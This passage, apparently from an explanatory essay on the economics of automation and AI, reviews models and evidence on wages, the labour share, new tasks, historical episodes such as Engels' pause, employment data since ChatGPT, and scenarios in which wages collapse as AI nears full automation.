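The proof requires that firms can keep using the old method on the old terms. In the earlier farm example, firms competed and everyone had a job, but the wage still fell from 5 sacks to 2.3 because there were only ten farms. Displaced workers could not use the old method on an eleventh farm, so the gain went to the landowners. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth that robots might require, which would also be an input in fixed supply. Data centre sites or electricity could have the same effect if nobody could supply more.

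A higher interest rate can also lower wages. In the corn example, the new method uses two sacks of capital for each day of work instead of one, so keeping everyone employed takes twice as much capital. If savers will lend that much only at 25 percent interest, the farmer repays 75 sacks and has 25 left for 30 days' work, so the wage falls to 0.83 sacks. Returning to the old method would not prevent the fall, since at 25 percent interest the farmer could pay only 0.75 sacks using it.

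Caselli and Manning could see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate permanently. In the standard theory they relied on, the long-run rate depends on growth and on how impatient savers are. If the return rises above that level, people save more until it comes back down. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply a reason by assuming that families occasionally spend or lose everything and start again from nothing. For the economy to hold more capital, the other families must then build up wealth faster, which they do only if the return is higher. In the basic version of this model, the gap between the return on wealth and savers' rate of impatience is proportional to capital's share of income after depreciation. If automation raised that share from 20 to 25 percent, the gap would widen by a quarter and stay wider.

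Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on American investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although interest on government bonds has fallen. When they applied a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in that period, it predicted lower real wages in the bottom and middle of the distribution. Many other things affected returns after 1980, so the increase doesn't prove that automation raised them. But their work shows that Caselli and Manning's result depends on a generous assumption about saving.

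The result can also fail if competition weakens. Workers still gain from new technology when sellers keep a constant markup, such as 20 percent over costs. But wages can fall if the technology lets sellers raise their markup, because owners then take more than the whole cost saving. Markups on American consumer products have risen since 2006, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

Caselli and Manning compare economies after they have finished adjusting, and that adjustment can take decades. A worker whose pay falls for twenty years while owners build up capital may retire before seeing the gain.

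They also recognise that their conclusion changes if robots become identical to people. The proof assumes that labour is the only input nobody can produce more of, which is why workers end up with the gains. If firms can build such robots, that assumption fails. Wages would then fall to zero in the long run, but so would prices, because nothing would limit production. Their method can't describe how an economy would get there.

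### The labour share that maximises wages

If wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, they may peak at a particular share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When machines are plentiful, giving them more tasks raises output enough to increase wages despite labour's smaller share. If automation goes too far, the extra output no longer makes up for the smaller share, and wages fall.

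In a simple version, one unit of capital does as much work in an automated task as one worker, and there are ten units of capital for each worker. Output per worker is then 10 to the power of capital's share of income, and the wage is that output multiplied by labour's share.

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.51 |
| 43% | 3.7 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.79 |
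| 1% | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 |

The wage is highest at a share of about 43 percent. Above that, more automation raises it, and below it, more automation lowers it.

Autor and Kausik compared labour's share of income with the level that would maximise wages in twelve countries: the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine members of the European Union. They conclude that the share is above that level in all twelve, so more automation should raise average pay. In the United States, where they had the longest record, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) is associated with 2.4 percent higher wages. On this estimate, the falling labour share accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Better technology and more capital per worker account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the share rose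 slightly after 1995, which by the same method reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the production function, the formula relating output to capital and labour. Autor and Kausik use one in which a single number measures how easily capital replaces labour, and they simplify it with an approximation that is accurate only when that number is close to 1. They estimate the number at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, where the margin of error is wide. They also assume that the labour share doesn't affect overall productivity, which makes a country's gain from automating a task depend heavily on its capital per hour of work.

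That makes the answer depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, the best labour share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked. For an economy with $180 of capital per hour worked, the best share is 19 percent when capital is measured in dollars and 10 percent when it is measured in cents. When it is measured in hundreds of dollars, the formula implies that any fall in the labour share lowers wages. The unit matters because choosing one amounts to assuming how much capital it takes to replace an hour of human work, and the data used don't record that.

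The estimate also implies that a fall in the labour share from 60 to 54 percent would raise wages by roughly a quarter and output by around 40 percent, without any additional capital. These gains are very large. In the earlier example, machines took over tasks that made up 6 percent of costs, so even if they had done those tasks for free, the direct saving would have been only 6 percent. The 16 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much workers have gained, though the theorem is still a good reason not to treat every fall in the labour share as a loss for them.

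Autor and Kausik add that their result applies only when technology or investment lowers labor's share of output. If firms lower it by using market power, they pay workers a smaller part of the same output, and wages fall.

The result doesn't extend to a labour share near zero either. American labour received between 58 and 68 percent of income from 1987 to 2019, which is weak evidence about an economy where it receives 5 percent. In their theorem, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, however much the economy produces. More capital can raise wages at any share above zero, but it may take a lot. In the table, capital per worker would have to grow about sixteenfold for workers with a 1 percent share to earn what they earned with 60 percent.

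### New tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, only new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. If automation takes over tasks worth 6 percent of costs and people get new ones worth 3 percent, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, rather than to 54 percent as it would without the new tasks. Output then has to rise by only about 5 percent for total pay to recover. If the new tasks are worth as much as the automated ones, the labour share doesn't fall.

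In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work with the lists of job titles the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's answers about their jobs. Staff add a title when enough people report a job that doesn't fit the existing list. "Airplane designer" appeared in the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010. Autor and colleagues compared editions, discarded titles that only renamed old jobs, and estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

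The estimate is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half of its workers were in new jobs. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. Wine waiters existed long before the Bureau added "sommelier" to its list in 2010, but there had been too few to list separately.

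To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians, who could then offer a new service. Occupations with 10 percent more augmentation gained new job titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Once they controlled for augmentation, automation had no clear link with new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected.

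Automation doesn't reliably produce the new tasks that would offset it. Those tasks depend on other inventions, which may not arrive at the same time, and on demand. New job titles appeared faster in occupations that an ageing or changing population needed more, and more slowly where Chinese imports reduced demand. Lower prices can therefore create work in a second way, since people who save money on chairs may spend it on services that then become specialised enough to need new occupations.

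New work often goes to different people from those who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980 it moved to well-paid professional jobs and, for people without a college education, mostly to low-paid health and personal services. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous thirty years partly to fewer new tasks, along with faster displacement and slower productivity growth.

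### Why people would get the new tasks

In the task model, a new task goes to people only if they do it more cheaply than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are cheaper when the task first appears. This was a reasonable assumption when every machine had to be designed for a particular job. A person could learn a new task from a colleague within weeks, but to automate it, an engineer had to study it, build a machine and find enough customers to pay for the machine. People therefore did new work first and sometimes kept it for decades.

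AI weakens that assumption, because a general-purpose model can attempt a task that nobody designed it for. If a new employee can learn a new task from a written description and a few examples, the model may be able to as well, and the developer can then run as many copies as customers want. New physical tasks may stay with people longer, because a robot also needs a suitable body.

Some job titles in the census lists exist only because a machine needed a person to run it, such as "automatic welding machine operator," new in 1940, and "controller, remotely piloted vehicle," new in 1980. Checking the work of AI systems may be a similar job, and it will last only until the systems no longer need checking or can check one another. Other new titles, such as "drama therapist" in 2018, depend more on what customers want. People may keep this work even when a machine could do it, if customers will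 pay extra for a person.

How long people keep a new task matters as much as how often new tasks appear. Suppose new tasks worth 1 percent of all work appear each year. If people keep each one for 30 years before machines take it over, new tasks make up about 30 percent of all work at any time. If machines take over after three years, that share is about 3 percent. AI could offset this by speeding up invention, but new tasks would have to appear ten times as fast to provide the same amount of work, and people would have to retrain every three years.

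The historical record isn't enough to determine how many new tasks people will get, because it leaves out new tasks that went straight to machines. Autor and colleagues couldn't measure those tasks because they relied on lists of job titles, which don't include tasks that no person has ever done for a living.

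## What two centuries of data and the first years of AI show

Employment and wage figures also reflect job losses and the effects of lower prices and new investment, which lists of job titles do not. Over the long run, these figures support the view that displaced labour finds other work, but the recovery has sometimes taken decades, and many displaced workers never shared in it.

### The long-run record

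About 27 million Americans had jobs in 1900, and roughly 41 percent of them worked in farming. Machines then took over most farm work. By 2025 about 163 million Americans had jobs, fewer than 2 percent of them on farms. The share of all Americans with a job, counting children and the old, rose from about 35 percent to almost 48 percent, partly because women moved into paid work.

Pay rose too, with real wages in Britain more than doubling between 1840 and 1900. Annual hours fell from around 3,000 for a full-time worker in the industrial countries of 1870 to between about 1,350 and 1,800 in most of them today. People therefore took part of the labour that machines saved as free time, which is one reason there was enough work to go round.

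These figures can't show how much of the recovery came from lower prices, because investment, new products and population growth were creating jobs at the same time.

### Engels' pause

From about 1790 to 1840, British output grew quickly while working-class wages barely changed. The economic historian Robert Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of those years in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845).

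| Britain | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, output per worker rose by about 177 percent and real wages by about 150 percent, so wages nearly caught up. But the pause didn't end until 1840, when somebody who had started work at 15 in 1790 was 65.

Economic historians disagree about what caused the pause. Allen argues that the new factories needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose first. Owners reinvested the profits, and wages rose once there was more capital for each worker. Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the early machines, often tended by children, mostly replaced skilled artisans, whereas later and larger machines needed skilled adults. Other explanations have little to do with machines. The population was growing fast, people were leaving the farms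 in large numbers, and war with France and then tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive. The more these factors mattered, the weaker the pause is as evidence about automation.

Some historians doubt that there was a pause in wage growth. Gregory Clark argues that the usual figures understate the growth of wages and overstate the growth of output. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf looked at men hired by the year, because historians who use daily wages have to guess how many days people worked. The pause largely disappears in their figures, but partly because people were working more days a year, which raised their annual income without raising their daily pay.

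Cotton handloom weavers did very badly, whatever happened to workers on average. The usual estimates, which are far below Marx's figure, put their number at about 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly earnings fell from more than 20 shillings in the best years after 1800 to about six in the early 1830s, while prices fell much less. Cheap yarn had drawn so many people into the trade that most of the drop came before 1820, when power looms were still few. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850, when only some 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

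Cotton factories employed about 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850. Including handloom weavers, the industry had about 366,000 workers in 1820 and 374,000 in 1850, so it replaced all the jobs it had lost. But many of the new workers were women and children, and older weavers tended to stay at their looms. They kept working for decades for less and less pay, as Wicksell's theory would predict, until hand weaving no longer paid enough to live on.

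### Studies that test compensation

In 1995, Vivarelli tried to measure each compensation route separately, using data for Italy and the United States from 1960 to 1988. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that falling prices were the most effective route in both countries. In the United States, which introduced more new products, technology increased employment overall. In Italy, the routes together did not make up for the jobs that process innovation removed. In a later study of 21 industrial countries from 1985 to 2009, Horst Feldmann found that innovation, measured by patents, tended to raise unemployment at first, but the effect did not last.

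Few economists have attempted such national tests, because it is hard to measure a whole country's technology and to separate routes that operate at the same time. Most studies instead compare industries or firms, usually treating research and development (R&D) spending as a sign of product innovation and equipment spending as a sign of process innovation. The table gives some of the results that Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz collect.

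| Sample | Process innovation or new equipment | Product innovation or R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Industries in 11 European countries, 1998–2011 | Fewer jobs | More jobs, mainly in medium- and high-tech industries |
| Industries in 19 European countries, 1998–2016 | Fewer jobs when firms replace equipment, somewhat more when they expand | Slightly more jobs |
| Firms in France, Germany, Spain and the UK, around 2000 | Fewer jobs | More jobs |
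| Spanish firms, 1991–2012 | No clear effect | More jobs |
| German manufacturers, 1982–2002 | More jobs | More jobs |

The first row comes from Mariacristina Piva and Vivarelli. Product innovation creates jobs in every row, but the results for process innovation vary. This may be partly because many surveys record only whether a firm changed its process, so a new conveyor belt counts as much as a fully automated factory. A review of 35 studies based on R&D and investment found that innovation usually had a small positive effect on employment, though the effect varied widely between studies.

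Automation can also look better for jobs in firm-level results than it is for the industry as a whole, because a firm that automates may take customers from its rivals, which economists call business stealing. Suppose one of the ten one-person chair workshops gets a machine that halves the work per chair. The workshop cuts its price and takes all the customers of three rivals. It now makes 80 chairs a week and employs two people, so a study of firms would find that automation doubled employment. But the three rivals have closed, and the trade has gone from ten jobs to eight.

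Business stealing may explain why studies of robots disagree. Most studies that follow individual firms, in countries such as France, Spain, Canada and Germany, find that firms with robots employ more people. Studies of whole industries tend to find losses, especially for less-skilled workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot.

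Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz find moderate job gains in the industries that develop AI. They doubt that hiring data scientists could make up for large job losses at the firms that use it.

### What happens to displaced workers

An economy can replace every lost job while the workers who lost them stay poorer. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms in the early 1980s. Six years later, they were earning about 25 percent less than expected had they kept their jobs. Even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot.

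How much workers lose from a layoff also depends on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Over the rest of their careers, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8 percent. Automation that put many people out of work at once could therefore cost each of them more than gradual automation would.

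Most of these layoffs had causes other than machines. Bessen and three colleagues studied automation directly, using Dutch records from 2000 to 2016. After a firm made a large investment in automation, its existing workers lost a total of about 9 percent of a year's pay over the next five years, mainly because they spent time out of work. Wage rates hardly changed. The average includes workers who kept their jobs, so those who left must have lost considerably more.

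American telephone operators are a rare case in which a machine removed nearly all of a common job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who came before them, because clerical and service work had grown. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in worse-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. This fits Marx's prediction that new recruits, not the people who lost their jobs, would fill the vacancies in other trades.

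### Employment since ChatGPT

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of American payrolls. They followed a fixed group of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
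| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell to 89 percent of its 2022 level. If it had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations, it would have reached 110 percent, so it was 19 percent lower than it would have been. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for about two-thirds of the loss of young people's jobs in the exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them.

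The study describes a pattern and can't prove that AI caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the difference between the most and least exposed fifths, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of an occupation's workers with degrees cut the difference to 9.1 points. That could mean that something else was hurting graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

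The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared. Since mid-2020 their relative position has fallen by about 30 points. Thirteen of those points reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

The evidence is weakest on the size of the effect. In a national census survey, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. In the payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, it grew by 13.2 points over the same period.

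French records show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) combines official data on permanent contracts with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least. Because hires and departures fell together, total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. This kind of slowdown protects people who already have a job at the expense of those looking for their first.

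Evidence from other countries is mixed. Research cited by SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in Britain, and an Irish government report described by Gizmodo reached the same conclusion for Ireland. In Canada, employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and less exposed occupations, although the number of programmers under 30 stagnated. A Statistics Canada study covered by CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) found that young people may be having more trouble getting work, but not necessarily because of AI.

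Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had better data on who was using AI. They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time on average, but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions or draft text and could not yet delegate a full day's work to it.

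None of these studies tests whether savings from AI lower prices and so create jobs elsewhere, but two sources offer hints. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, finds that output in computer programming has been rising in both France and the United States while employment has begun to fall, mainly among young entrants. On those figures, demand for programming has grown too slowly to maintain employment in the industry. Genre and Parpais describe a survey in early 2026 of some 7,000 French firms, which expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity and moderately reduce employment. The firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly over that period, though competition may force them to cut prices anyway.

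American workers' share of output in nonfarm businesses was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. It had been above 60 percent for most of the twentieth century. Most of the fall came before generative AI, so AI can't be the main cause.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect, partly because firms' use of it is still modest. The lack of mass unemployment is therefore reassuring about AI as firms were using it up to mid-2026, but much less reassuring about AI that can do most jobs.

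### From the past to near-full automation

Employment has recovered from every earlier wave of machines, so many economists reason that it will probably recover from AI. That long record comes entirely from economies in which people did a large part of the work more cheaply than any machine could. When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers' children could go to factories, and when machines spread through the factories, the next generation could go to offices, shops and hospitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the continued employment and rising wages of the past to the generality of human abilities, which let people move to work that machines couldn't do. Under near-full automation, there would be far less of that work.

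Two centuries of data therefore contain many examples of partial automation but none of near-full automation. Employment can rise through most of the automation process and still collapse at the end, as in the earlier calculation for a single industry.

Demand for horses followed that pattern. Railways took over long-distance transport in the nineteenth century, but goods still had to get to and from the station, and farms needed animals to pull the new machinery. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing until about 1915, when it reached roughly 26 million. Then lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 there were about three million. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that human labour could follow the same path. The comparison is limited because people can learn new trades, own machines and vote, and customers may prefer to deal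 with a person. But it shows that demand for a kind of labour can grow through a century of mechanisation and then collapse once machines can do the rest.

The best reply is that people have predicted the end of human work many times and have always been wrong. Sismondi thought in 1815 that the market for stockings could hardly grow further. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson in a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machines would need less and less human labour. American employment has more than doubled since then. These forecasters could see which tasks machines were taking over but not which new tasks would replace them. Nobody in 1940 could have listed all the job titles that the census has added since, and a list made today of the work that will be left for people after AI is probably incomplete too.

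This is a strong argument against anyone who predicts unemployment by counting the existing jobs that AI can do. It is weaker against the claim that wages or employment would fall if machines could do nearly everything, including most new tasks, because the earlier forecasts failed in a world where machines were far from that point. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he did not expect mass unemployment. By 1985 the United States had about 36 million more people in work. That growth does not show whether he was right about employment, because the machines he predicted had not arrived.

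## When most tasks are automated but some still need people

The historical record includes nothing close to near-full automation, so economists study it with models. In many of these models, the work that still needs people becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. That can keep wages rising for a long time, but wages can also collapse while some tasks still need people.

### Baumol's cost effect

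In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did when it was written. But factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their pay has risen. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This is Baumol's cost effect, in which work that machines can't speed up gets more expensive relative to everything else.

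Whether people then find jobs in that work depends on how buyers respond. Suppose a household spends £100 a week, half of it on goods at £1 each and half on care for an elderly parent at £10 an hour. Machines make the goods cheaper, but an hour of care still takes an hour of somebody's time. Suppose also that when goods become 1 percent cheaper relative to care, the household buys 0.5 percent more goods relative to care, which economists call an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

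| Price of goods | Spent on goods | Spent on care | Goods bought | Hours of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £50 | £50 | 50 | 5 |
| 10p | £24 | £76 | 240 | 7.6 |
| 1p | £9 | £91 | 909 | 9.1 |

The household ends up with 18 times as many goods but spends much less on them. It spends the savings on more care, so carers get more work and their wages buy far more goods. Goods and care are gross complements in this example. If the elasticity were 2, they would be gross substitutes, and at a price of 10p the household would spend £91 on goods and buy less than an hour of care.

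The gain is limited even when goods and care are complements. If goods became free, the household could spend its whole £100 on care, but that would buy only ten hours, twice what it bought at the start.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the tasks that make up production. It calls these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. A hospital with unlimited scans and perfect diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its staff can look after.

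Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. If σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Making all cognitive work unlimited and free, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19 percent. These figures are low partly because the formula leaves out any extra output from displaced people who move to the remaining tasks. They also depend heavily on σ. With σ at 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

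Computers provide some evidence that σ is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Computing became so much cheaper that this share fell even though businesses used far more of it. AI may not follow the same pattern. In task models, the share of income that goes to machines falls when they get better at tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones, and AI is doing both.

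Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which machines never learn to do 5 percent of tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. By their formula, perfecting the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining work, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Machine work would be so cheap that the machine owners' share of income would shrink towards zero, and almost all income would go to the people doing the last 5 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

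### Three scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper published by the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues estimate how weak links could affect American workers by 2030. They divide workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and AI affects only these. The rest include builders, electricians, cooks and care assistants.

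The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so if AI makes accountants 10 percent faster, clients buy only about 5 percent more of their work, and some accountants have to look for other jobs, which may take a long time. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move to the other occupational group. To match that figure, the model treats a search outside a person's own group as only 17 percent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in their substantial scenario and 4 percent in their extreme one, because many people would be looking for unfamiliar work at once. The two lower figures are guesses, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure the effect. Employers in the growing occupations also need time to advertise new jobs. Wages for cognitive work adjust slowly too, closing half of the gap each year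 to the level at which everyone would have work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks now done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages* | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
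| Other wages* | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Compared with the same economy without AI.

The first four rows are assumptions, and the model calculates the rest. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers led to results close to those in the substantial scenario.

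Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario because that work now limits how much the economy can produce. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, builders can start more projects and need more construction workers. Few of the displaced office workers can do that work at short notice, so employers must pay more to those who can.

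### Why total pay hardly changes

All American workers together earn almost the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. If GDP without AI is 1, a labour share of 60 percent makes total pay 0.60. With AI, the labour share is 45 percent and GDP is 1.32, so total pay is still about 0.60. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount in total. All the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would be without AI.

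If the labour share keeps falling, GDP has to grow faster and faster to keep total pay the same.

| Labour share | GDP needed for the same total pay | Years to get there at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1.33 | 15 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 35 | 5 |
| 6% | 10 | 116 | 16 |

When labor's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 percent, GDP has to rise by a third to keep total pay the same. When the share falls from 21 to 6 percent, GDP has to grow to three and a half times its size. Growth of 15 percent a year, about the rate the extreme scenario reaches by 2030, would be enough if the share took 16 years to fall from 60 to 6 percent. If it took only eight years, total pay would end up at less than a third of its original level.

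Total pay can also fall in milder scenarios. Korinek and colleagues tried a version with as much AI as in the substantial scenario, but with 90 percent of its use replacing people, no new tasks and capital that is slow to expand. GDP rises by 7 percent and total pay falls by about 7 percent. In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7 percent in the main version, but it would rise by 30 percent if investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return, and fall by 9 percent if they were much less willing to supply it.

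### Robots and falling demand

The model's most important omission is robots. In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model rapid progress in robotics. The 34 percent gain for other workers depends on physical work still needing people. If robots could also lay bricks and cook meals, wages in those jobs would face downward pressure too, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a set of slides for a June 2026 talk at the Bank of England, lists robots that build more robots, and so devalue physical labour, among the things to expect "soon".

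The model also leaves out falling demand, so it can't produce a spiral in which layoffs reduce sales and lead to more layoffs. Nor does it include the extra demand from building data centres, which would have the opposite effect.

Several economists read a draft, and Anthropic lists their unresolved criticisms. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

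### When wages fall before the last task is automated

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks. People can do any task, but on tasks that machines can also do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

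Imagine an economy with 1,000 tasks, 1,000 people and 10,000 machines. If machines can do 800 of the tasks, there are five people on each of the other 200 tasks and 12.5 machines on each automated one. Because people are scarcer on their tasks than machines are on theirs, a person earns more than a machine costs. If machines can do 909 tasks, there are about 11 people on each human task and 11 machines on each automated one. Beyond that point, people are no longer scarcer, and some have to go back to tasks that machines can do, where an employer won't pay them more than a machine costs.

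Korinek and Suh illustrate this with an elasticity of 0.2, which makes the tasks strong complements. Their formula gives these results when the number of machines stays fixed.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

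Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by 85 percent, back to where they started, as machines take over another 8 percent of tasks. At that point, 9 percent of tasks still need people.

More machines would postpone the fall in wages. With 20,000 machines instead of 10,000, people would stay scarce until machines could do about 95 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks, and investment, which adds machines for them to work alongside. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

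| Scenario | Spread of task difficulty | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always harder tasks, and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
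| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain very hard | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last scenario, wages recover because investment adds enough machines to make people scarce again. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, this happens once there are more than 19 machines per person. If only 1 percent did, the threshold would be 99. Jones and Tonetti's hopeful case, in which nearly all income goes to the last 5 percent of tasks, can therefore follow a period of very low wages.

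When there are always harder tasks for people to move on to, faster automation speeds up wage growth, but only up to a point. With the values Korinek and Suh use, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and by 18 percent if they take over 9 percent. At 15 percent, wage growth drops to 6 percent. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces investment and wages fall to what a machine earns.

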